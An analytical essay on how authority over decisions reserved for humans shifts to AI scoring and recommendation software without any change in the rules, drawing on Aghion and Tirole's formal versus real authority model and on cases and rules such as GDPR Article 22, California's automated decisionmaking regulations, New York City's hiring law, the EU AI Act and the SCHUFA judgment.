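# How Decisions Reserved for Humans Pass to AI Without a Change in the Rules

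## Decisions reserved for humans and how authority can move without a repeal

Many laws, military directives and company policies reserve certain decisions for humans, such as refusing someone credit, selecting a target or launching a nuclear weapon. A legislature can transfer a reserved decision to AI by changing the rule. But AI can also come to determine the decision while the rule stays the same, because such rules usually govern who gives the final approval, and AI can take over most of what happens before then.

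Suppose a loan officer at a European bank has sixty files to close in an eight-hour day, which leaves her eight minutes for each. For one of them, the bank's software collects the applicant's account history, computes a score, writes a half-page summary and marks the file "refuse". The officer reads the summary, finds nothing odd and signs. She would also have signed if the software had marked the same file "accept". The refusal letter carries her name, and under the bank's rules she made the decision.

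The officer is invented, but people in many jobs now work from machine recommendations. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of American legislation, mentions physicians, public sector workers and human resources managers who use such recommendations in decisions about health coverage, public benefits and employment.

### Forms of rule

Rules that reserve a decision for people mostly take one of three forms: a ban on solely automated decisions, a standard of human judgment, or a flat ban on AI making one named decision.

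The best-known ban on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Under all three exceptions, the decision may not rest on especially sensitive data, such as health records,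 unless further conditions are met.

Much depends on the word "solely". Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing counts as automated when it takes place without human intervention, and the loan officer's signature is an intervention of a kind. But a signature alone does not satisfy regulators, who expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data, according to *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion piece from the World Economic Forum.

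The U.S. Defense Department's weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. This standard sets no fixed minimum of human involvement, so somebody has to work out how much is appropriate for each system and setting. Khan found similarly open wording in American bills on civilian uses of AI, some of which require "meaningful review" and others "significant oversight".

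A flat ban bars AI from a named decision. Members of Congress have proposed one for launching nuclear weapons. Khan reports that a 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms in denying healthcare benefits. A 2026 Illinois bill on nursing lists the tasks AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans and decisions on triage, admission and discharge.

### The stages of a decision

What people call "the decision" is usually the end of a longer process. One workable division has seven stages: gathering information, summarising it, drawing up options, recommending one, choosing, carrying out the choice, and reviewing it.

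In the loan case, software gathered the account history, summarised it and recommended refusal. It also set the options, since the officer's screen had buttons for "accept" and "refuse" but no way to offer a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor. The officer chose "refuse". Software then sent the letter, and nobody will review the refusal unless the applicant complains.

Organisations have good reasons to use AI in the early stages of a decision. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, an economics paper on AI in management, lists what managers gain: software can sort incoming cases so that they see the ones that matter, propose actions that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find, condense long material into readable summaries, and let them test trade-offs back and forth. All of this happens before the manager chooses, and it saves managers' attention, which is scarce. Park adds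 that a recommendation differs from a prediction because it proposes an action and comes with reasons, and once a busy manager routinely receives such proposals, decision support begins to work as delegated judgement.

Authority can be divided in the same way. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, assigns authority separately for each action, so one party may be allowed to propose work, another to approve it and a third to stop it. Under this framework, human approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

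Of these stages, most rules that reserve decisions for humans cover only the choosing. Article 22 covers the decision itself and, in some cases, gives a right to human intervention after a machine has chosen. A 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement" is looser still. American bills that would let nurses or newsroom staff reject a system's output also apply at the point of choosing. Some European rules cover the later stages. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto point out in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that the EU's AI Act requires people to be able to supervise certain systems while they run. They also note that the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires qualified staff at the complaint stage, after an automated system may already have taken a post down.

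Fewer rules cover the stages before the choice. The Illinois nursing bill does, because an assessment is a way of gathering information. A 2026 California bill in Khan's survey goes further for decisions about workers and would require the human reviewer to compile evidence independently of the algorithm's recommendation. Under a rule like that, the loan officer could not finish sixty files in a day, which suggests how much of the decision the usual rules leave open to AI.

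### Formal and real authority

Economists described this gap long before current AI systems existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their examples all involved people. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. They also observed that a country's president has real control over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

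In their model, a principal holds the right to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates them and proposes one. At the start all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would want to pick blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Learning takes effort for both. If the principal learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent has proposed. If only the agent learns them, she approves the agent's proposal, because the alternative is to guess. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

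The agent therefore has real authority when the principal is in the dark and the agent is not, which happens with probability (1−E)e. Two sets of values show how far this can move:

| What happens | E = 0.6, e = 0.5 | E = 0.1, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal learns the facts and decides | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Only the agent learns them, and the principal approves its proposal | 0.20 | 0.855 |
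| Neither learns them, and nothing goes ahead | 0.20 | 0.045 |

The principal has the same formal authority in both columns, since she may overrule the agent in every case. Yet the agent's real authority rises from one case in five to more than five in six. Neither change alone produces a rise this large. The agent's share of real authority is 0.38 if only the agent improves, and 0.45 if only the principal becomes less attentive.

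In the loan officer's case, E is the chance that she works out for herself whether the applicant is a good risk, and e is the chance that the software does. Park applies the distinction to AI in the same way and concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

The two probabilities are also linked, and I think this is the most useful part of the model for anyone thinking about AI.

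The principal checks until the added burden of checking a little more equals the added benefit. Aghion and Tirole write this as (1−αe)B = g′(E), where E is how hard she checks and e is the probability that the agent is informed about the projects. B is what her preferred project is worth to her, and g′(E) is the added burden. α measures how well the agent's interests match hers, and in the simplest case it is the probability that both prefer the same project. When the agent is more likely to be informed, the left side shrinks, so the principal checks less.

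Suppose extra checking gets harder in proportion to E, scaled so that the condition becomes E = 1−αe, and set α at 0.9. When e rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the principal's E falls from 0.55 to about 0.15, and the agent's real authority rises from 0.23 to 0.81. The principal checks less as a sensible response to a better adviser, without anyone cutting her hours or telling her to trust the machine.

E can fall for other reasons too. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with too many matters under her authority loses effective control and endorses proposals she would have turned down. Lost skill may have the same effect. The World Economic Forum piece argues that people stay competent to check a system by practising the task, which the system now does for them. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The mechanism is plausible, though the piece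 offers more argument than measurement.

The principal can still be better off by her own standards. In the small example, giving up control raises her expected payoff, after the cost of checking, from about 0.60B to 0.87B. Schwemer and Koivisto make a related criticism of European law. They argue that it risks entrenching flawed practices simply because humans carry them out, while ignoring what well-designed automation could improve.

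That argument has two limits. The payoff in the model is the principal's, but a rule like Article 22 protects the applicant, who does not appear in the model. The principal also has to know α. If she believes the software's errors are rarer or less harmful than they are, she will check too little and have few chances to discover her mistake.

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for loosening control is that an agent who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. This argument does not apply to software, which, unlike a human agent, does not perform worse because a loan officer rejects its recommendations.

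Formal authority has some value even to a principal who has learned nothing about the projects. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if some projects would harm her and the agent can supply verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled those projects out. A loan officer could likewise decline to sign a rejection until the file contains proof that the debts listed belong to the applicant.

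The timing of approval also matters. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and may intervene. (Some writers use "in the loop" more loosely, for any process with a human part.) The 1997 paper describes a close counterpart to the second arrangement, which it calls contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. She intervenes only if the loss she would prevent exceeds that cost. If reversing a refusal takes a bank €500 of staff time, errors that cost it less than €500 will stand. Khan worries about businesses that reassure the public by saying a human is in the process while pushing workers towards merely monitoring it.

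### Erosion, amendment and delegation

Erosion is a loss of human real authority over a reserved decision while the rule reserving it stays in force. The definition covers real authority held by any person, including someone other than the signer. Suppose the loan officer's predecessor also signed whatever was submitted, but a junior clerk had prepared it. The predecessor put no more thought into signing, yet the clerk had real authority over the loan. When the bank replaces the clerk with software, no human has that authority any longer, even though nothing changes for the person who signs.

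Open amendment, wise or not, differs from erosion because it gives opponents a text to oppose and identifiable institutions to lobby. The United Kingdom repealed Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR and replaced it with four new articles, according to the legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*. In the EU, the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to EU digital law. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the network of digital rights groups EDRi, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported with some relief, in *The Digital Omnibus*, that a draft compromise among member states left the proposal out. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital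 rulebook* (2026).

Lawful, deliberate delegation is not erosion either. A lender that obtains an applicant's explicit consent, automates the decision and provides the required safeguards is using an exception the legislature wrote into the rule. Organisations can also delegate by explicit policy. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes one that continually adjusts an AI model's authority as evidence about the model comes in. Somebody has to adopt such a policy and can be held responsible for it. Aghion and Tirole similarly distinguish a superior who knowingly leaves minor matters to subordinates from one who rubber-stamps because she does not know enough to do otherwise.

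Real cases can be messier than these categories. In May 2026, US federal judge Colleen McMahon blocked the mass termination of grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, had described using ChatGPT and keywords about diversity to carry out the cuts, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). McMahon found that the DOGE staff lacked the authority to make those decisions and had unlawfully used protected characteristics such as race and gender as criteria.

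The cuts were undone partly because the DOGE staff lacked the formal authority to make them. The ruling did not depend on how much ChatGPT had contributed. If officials with the proper authority had signed the same list after a quick look, the objection about authority would probably have been much harder to make, but the objection about discrimination would have remained.

### Outcome sensitivity

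A natural measure of whether a decision has eroded is outcome sensitivity, which is how often the final outcome changes when only the AI's output is changed. The bank could take a hundred closed files, give each to two comparable officers, and mark it "refuse" for one and "accept" for the other. If the two officers reach different outcomes on ninety of the files, the mark determines most of the outcomes, but if they differ on only five, it has very little effect. A careful bank would also run some files with identical marks to see how often officers differ anyway.

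A simpler figure, the share of cases in which the human agrees with the AI, can be badly misleading. Most files are easy, so two competent judges of the same file will usually agree, and they would agree just as often if neither had seen the other's answer.

In the model, the principal accepts the agent's proposal if she is uninformed, or if she is informed and wants the same thing, so her rate of agreement is 1−E(1−α). With α at 0.9, the attentive principal in the table (E = 0.6) agrees with 94 per cent of proposals, and the inattentive one (E = 0.1) agrees with 99 per cent. An auditor could easily take the two for the same sort of reviewer. But if someone replaced the proposal with another that the principal could not tell apart from it without checking, the outcome would change in 40 per cent of the attentive principal's cases and 90 per cent of the inattentive one's.

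High agreement can even come from human influence over the machine. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates understates her power if they hold back proposals they expect her to reject. Software can produce the same pattern without anticipating rejection, because a system trained on officers' past decisions will tend to recommend what those officers would have done anyway.

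Frequent disagreement does not prove that a person is in control. An officer who cuts every credit limit the software proposes by a tenth has an override rate (the share of recommendations she rejects or changes) of 100 per cent. Yet the software's number still determines every limit she sets, and if that number doubles, so does her limit.

Outcome sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. A doctor's choice of treatment should change when a blood test changes, but this doesn't mean the laboratory has taken over the decision. A more informative experiment deliberately includes an error that the reviewer could catch, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan when the bank statements in the file show a comfortable income and no missed payments. An officer who approves the loan anyway is still making the decision. If she refuses it, she may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow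 a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, or she may not have had time to open the statements. The software determined the outcome of the refusal under either explanation, but the remedy would be different.

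## Narrow definitions of a decision

A rule that reserves decisions for humans applies only to what it defines as a decision, or to the tools it defines as making one. Other software is exempt, however much it affects the result. A company therefore has a reason to describe its software as assistance. If a score counts as only "one input", the company may not have to warn anyone about it, offer an alternative or answer to a regulator. The same incentive exists wherever duties depend on a category, including the categories armed forces use for autonomous weapons.

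The description may be honest, since a lot of software only assists. But an employer can truthfully call a score "advice" even if swapping candidates' scores would change most of its recruiter's choices.

### California's three definitions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) published successive definitions of "automated decisionmaking technology", along with its reasons for changing them. A law approved by the state's voters in 2020 required the agency to write rules on businesses' use of this technology. The rules were to give people rights to opt out of it and to obtain information about it. The law did not define the term.

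The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) started with a broad definition. Its *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) covered any system that processes personal information and uses computation, as all or part of a process, to make or execute a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". This included tools that only helped a person decide. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked*, compared the definition to the broadest parts of Colorado's privacy regulations, which cover "human involved automated processing".

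Even this draft had exceptions to the opt-out. In one of its examples, a service that must screen thousands of résumés within hours to fill same-day jobs could argue that screening them without the technology would be futile. But a business relying on that exception had to write down its reasons and give them to the agency within five business days of a request.

In November 2024 the agency opened formal rulemaking with narrower wording. The CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. Technology met the last criterion if a person used its output as "a key factor", for example by treating a score as a primary factor.

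The agency used two examples about promotions to show where it wanted the line. A spreadsheet is covered if a business uses it to run a regression to find what its best managers have in common, and then promotes junior staff who share those traits, because the software works out what counts as merit. It isn't covered if a manager uses it to combine the evaluation scores that colleagues gave each candidate, even if the total determines who gets promoted, because it is adding up judgments that people have already made. The distinction is sensible, but to apply it a business would have to consider how the software is used as well as what type it is.

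The final version dropped "facilitate" altogether. The agency's board adopted it by five votes to none on 24 July 2025. It covers technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decisionmaking, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the test for human involvement in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). The reviewer must meet all three conditions:

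- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A grocery chain might receive 400 applications for ten jobs and use software to score every applicant from 0 to 100. Whether the rule covers the tool depends on the version of the rule and on how the recruiter uses the scores.

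| What the recruiter does | 2023 draft | 2024 proposal | 2025 adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens only the 20 highest-scoring files | Covered | Covered | Covered, at least for the 380 unopened files |
| Reads all 400 files and treats the score as the main factor | Covered | Covered | Not covered, if she meets the three conditions |
| Reads all 400 files and uses the score as a minor check | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered, if she meets the three conditions |

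The 2025 change matters most in the middle row. A recruiter can understand the score, read every file and have full power to disagree, yet still let the score settle nearly every case. The three conditions cover her knowledge, work and authority, but not how far the score determines the result, which the "key factor" wording was at least meant to capture.

The top row shows that the adopted text still has some force. That entry is an interpretation, but the agency's replies to public comments, in CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, support it. Commenters asked the agency to exempt the search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants, and to require only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs, without having to review each one. The agency rejected both requests and replied that search software used without human involvement to make a significant decision would be covered.

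If the tool is covered, the chain must assess its risks, tell applicants about it beforehand and explain on request how it worked in their case. As the National Law Review's *California Set to Implement New Privacy Regulations* (2025) explains, the chain must also let applicants opt out unless an exception applies, for example because it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. If the tool isn't covered, these provisions give applicants none of these protections, and they may never learn that they were scored.

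The agency also narrowed the list of "significant decisions" to which these duties apply. It removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services, but kept lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

The agency narrowed its proposal in public, after taking comments and before the rule bound anyone. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*, expected the regulations to take effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The narrowing was therefore not erosion, which requires a rule already in force. But the wording the agency chose determines how much a tool can influence a decision without being covered.

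### The dispute over the narrowing

The CPPA explained its definition in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. It wanted to focus for now on decisions made without any human involvement, which it considered riskier, and to make the rules simpler to follow and closer to those of other jurisdictions. It added that it might revisit the definition.

The agency also faced political pressure. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* describes sustained opposition from industry, a letter from the governor and concerned legislators, and a board member's worry that the drafts went beyond the statute. The advocacy group thought the agency had caved in to large companies.

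Business groups also made a legal argument. The California Chamber of Commerce told the agency that its draft exceeded its statutory powers and encroached on the work of the legislature and governor (CalChamber, 2025). The narrower reading of the statute is based on the words "automated decisionmaking", a term from European privacy law, where the restrictions apply to decisions made solely by automated means. On this view, a manager who reads a score and then chooses has made a human decision, which a power to regulate automated decisions does not cover. One commenter thought even "substantially replace" went too far.

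The agency answered that the statute is not limited to "solely" automated decisions. I find this persuasive on the statute's scope, because the statute expressly includes profiling, and a business can profile someone without deciding anything about them. But the agency then adopted a definition that comes fairly close to "solely" in practice. The difference is that California specifies what the human has to do.

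There is also a practical case for a narrower rule. Commenters warned that broad wording would cover decades-old business tools, such as software that tracks safety figures or determines who qualifies for a routine bonus. The exemption for human involvement also gives companies a reason to employ competent reviewers with real authority. An article in the National Law Review tells companies that with enough human involvement they can use these technologies and still avoid "burdensome compliance activities".

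Critics fear that companies will respond to the same incentive by only appearing to have humans review decisions. Consumer Watchdog expects some to argue that humans are monitoring their systems when the humans are there "in name only". A coalition including the ACLU of Northern California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in EPIC's *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025) that companies would present a system as one input among many while making clear to staff, through implicit policies, that it was the input to trust. The coalition was objecting to the 2024 wording, so keeping "key factor" would not have satisfied it.

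The coalition also complained that the new text exempts tools where a human has even "glancing involvement", though the text, taken literally, requires much more than that. Other commenters wanted the text to say that reviewers need enough time and resources. The agency declined, saying that a reviewer who must analyse an output already has to spend the necessary time on it.

Consumer Watchdog repeats an account from the nonprofit TechEquity, drawn from a news report, of doctors at the insurer Cigna who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000. A review that short would almost certainly fail under the agency's reading, but someone outside the company has to find out how long the reviews take.

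The agency also insists, correctly, that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", since using a covered tool without following the rules would be illegal. But the business is still the first to judge whether its own software is covered. If it wrongly decides that the tool is not covered, nobody receives the notice that might have prompted a complaint.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried a rule of this kind, Local Law 144. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools whose simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi, 2025, *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs*). This sounds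 broader than California's final text because it still includes "assist".

The city's implementing rule removed much of that breadth. Under it, a tool counts only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgment. If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and references 20 per cent, the score does not outweigh the interview. The tool therefore falls outside the rule, even though a different score could easily change who gets the job.

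Enforcement of the law began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, student investigators spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites for audits and notices. Of these employers, 267 had open jobs covered by the law. Among those 267, the investigators found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, about 5 and 4 per cent, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

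These figures do not show how many employers are breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking it, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool is not covered, and its website does not show which. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, a summary of the research, lists employers' discretion to decide whether they are covered as one reason for the low numbers, and adds that some claim their tools fall outside the definition. A separate obstacle is that many employers lack the data on applicants' race and gender that a bias audit needs.

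Later work supports this. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, though some companies on that list may not have been using a covered tool to hire in New York.

The strongest official evidence is a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of how the responsible city department enforced the law. The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These instances are not proven violations, but the gap means that the department's low count was a poor measure of what employers were doing. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints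 and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city has since promised improvements.

A complaint-driven system suits this law badly, because an applicant who receives no notice has little basis for a complaint. Yet Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that, even without enforcement, some New York employers backed away from automated hiring tools altogether. If the law's aim was to keep people in charge of hiring, a missing audit from one of those employers would be a sign that it had worked.

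### Exempting preparatory work in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for some systems that only assist human decisions. The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk, including hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from past patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or carry out a preparatory task.

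The Act's introductory text gives modest examples. Sorting incoming documents into categories counts as a narrow procedural task, polishing the language of a finished document counts as improving completed work, and translating documents before someone assesses them counts as preparation. Software may also flag that a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern.

Two provisions make this exemption harder to abuse. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the grocery chain's supplier could not claim the exemption by calling its applicant scores preparatory. A provider that considers its listed system exempt must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and show it to the authorities on request. As enacted in 2024, the Act also required the provider to register the system. An official who doubts the provider's conclusion can therefore examine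 the basis for it, as the California agency could have done under its 2023 exception for same-day hiring.

The hard cases involve preparatory software that does not profile anyone. A mistranslated reference could lead an employer to reject an applicant, yet the EU AI Act gives translation as an example of harmless preparation. The phrase "materially influencing the outcome" suggests that what matters is how much the software's output could change the decision, but Article 6(3) does not require a provider to measure this.

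### When a computer's letter is not a decision

Definitions can also fail people when no human has decided anything. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office had sent an Australian taxpayer a letter with a payout figure of about A$839,000, which it described as including an estimated interest charge. He paid in time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest and that nobody had ever decided to waive it.

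An officer had entered details into a computer system that produced the letter from a template, and he had not checked the letter before it went out. The Full Court of the Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest.

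The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, argued that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now work, since departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. The majority's approach allowed an agency to send someone an official letter and later deny having made the decision the letter appeared to announce.

The facts were unusual, and the technology was a template, not AI. But the reasoning could matter for AI because Australian law lets people challenge many government acts in court only if they are "decisions". If a machine produces a result alone, requiring a human mental process may leave the affected person with no decision to challenge or rely on, even though the requirement seems to protect human authority. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. The EU's highest court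 has moved in the opposite direction from the *Pintarich* majority, holding in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

### Changing the rule openly

A legislature that wants more automation can avoid these arguments by permitting it. The United Kingdom did this in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22. The old article allowed fully automated significant decisions under only three exceptions. The Act allows them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits where especially sensitive data is involved. The organisation must tell people about the decision and still offer them the safeguards that applied under the old contract and consent exceptions, including the right to human intervention.

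A British employer that wants software to reject applicants by itself therefore has less reason to pretend that a person took part. It still has some reason, because the safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also lets ministers make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the definition could shift again without a new Act. Parliament would have to approve those regulations in a public vote.

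The European Commission proposed clarifying the word "necessary" in Article 22. The existing article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but someone could object that automation is not necessary if a human could make the decision. The proposal would have ruled out that objection, so a bank could have let its software refuse loans alone even if a loan officer was available to read the files. The EU member states left this change out of their draft compromise, and the existing article still applies unless the European Parliament and the Council agree to amend it.

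## Automated scores, summaries and triage before the decision

However broadly a law defines a decision, software can settle much of a case before the official opens it, through the scores, summaries, rankings and alerts she receives before deciding. Decision-makers relied on such inputs long before AI, as when judges read clerks' memos and doctors read laboratory results. The risk depends on how much of the case the official can still examine directly.

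An official who sees only a score has no basis for treating cases with the same score differently. Suppose a hundred loan applicants each score 62, and 70 of them would repay. The loan officer cannot tell which 70. If she accepts them all, she makes 30 bad loans, and if she refuses them all, she turns away 70 people who would have repaid. A colleague with the applicants' bank statements could tell many of the good risks from the bad.

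She may still choose the cut-off, and that policy choice has large consequences. But once she has set the cut-off, her decision on each applicant depends only on which side of it the score falls.

### A score that only sorts the files

Most organisations give their officials the file as well as the score. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 permit applications, and one official reads every file and makes every decision. Software gives each application a risk score but recommends nothing. The score only determines how long she spends on each file. She spends forty minutes on each of the 200 riskiest and three minutes on each of the other 800, which takes about 173 hours in total. Spending forty minutes on every file would take about 667 hours.

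Suppose also that 300 of the applications contain a flaw that justifies refusal. In 100 of them the flaw is obvious, such as a missing signature, and she can catch it in three minutes. In the other 200 it is hidden, such as a bank statement that contradicts the declared income, and she finds it only if she reads for forty minutes. The remaining 700 applications are sound, and she approves them however long she looks.

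Outcome sensitivity is the share of files whose result changes when their score is changed enough to move them to the other pile. In either pile, the reviewer approves the 700 sound applications and refuses the 100 with obvious flaws. She refuses the 200 with hidden flaws only if they are in the close-reading pile, and otherwise approves them. Outcome sensitivity is therefore 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent, and two in three among the applications that deserve refusal.

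The quality of the score makes no difference to this figure, although it matters a great deal to the agency:

| | Score no better than chance | Useful score |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed applications among the 200 she reads closely | 60 | 120 |
| Applications she refuses | 140 | 180 |
| Flawed applications she approves | 160 | 120 |
| Outcomes that a changed score would reverse | 200 | 200 |

The useful score lets her catch 40 more flawed applications in the same number of hours. That is a good argument for triage, and an agency that can't spare 667 hours has to choose which applications to read closely somehow.

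If the score favours one group, the official's decisions can make the other look riskier. Say 500 of the applicants come from country A and 500 from country B, with the same rates of obvious and hidden flaws. The software sends 160 files from A and 40 from B for close reading, chosen at random within each country. The official will refuse 82 applicants from A and 58 from B, so people from A appear to be about 40 per cent more likely to deserve refusal. If the agency then retrains the software on these human decisions, the software will learn to rate applicants from A as riskier.

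An auditor could easily miss all of this. The records would show that a person read 1,000 files and decided 1,000 cases. The override rate would not help, because the software made no recommendations for her to reject.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a case in which SCHUFA, a private German company, produced a score and a lender made the decision. SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. It groups each person with others who share certain characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as those others did.

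A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. The company told her her score, which Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) gives as 85.96 per cent, and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

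The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The lender could also argue that Article 22 did not apply to it. As Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, one of the lender's employees had made the final decision, so the refusal was arguably not "solely" automated. Noguera adds that companies had generally believed a final human step was enough to keep them outside the article. If both arguments had succeeded, software could have determined the refusal without either company having made an automated decision under Article 22.

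On 7 December 2023 the Court rejected SCHUFA's argument. It read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. It held that the score significantly affected applicants because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

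Under this reasoning, the bank employee's part in the refusal is largely irrelevant, because the Court treated the scoring, in which no human took part, as a decision in its own right.

The Court ruled this way because it worried that if the score were only a "preparatory act", an agency could determine who gets credit without meeting any of Article 22's conditions. The applicant would also lose her right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank, even if it owed her one, generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

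The Court did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. Automated scoring is still legal if it falls under one of Article 22's exceptions, and the Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law authorised it. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it did, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, they also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ.

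### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court gave no percentage and no method for measuring reliance on the score. Refusing low scorers "in almost all cases" was enough to count as drawing strongly on it, but it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 60 per cent of them would also meet that test.

The finding is also weaker evidence than it looks because, like any rate of agreement, it includes people whom a careful bank would have refused without seeing a score. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, who are nearly identical in other respects. If the bank refuses 90 per cent of people one point below the cut-off and 20 per cent of people one point above it, the score determines about seven in ten outcomes near the cut-off. Courts could ask for these figures without an experiment, since the bank already has the data.

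It is less clear who would have to produce them. The GDPR requires an organisation that controls personal data to be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles. The Court repeated this requirement but did not say who must prove how heavily a lender relied on someone else's score. The agency knows the formula and the lender knows its refusal rates, but the applicant may have only a letter.

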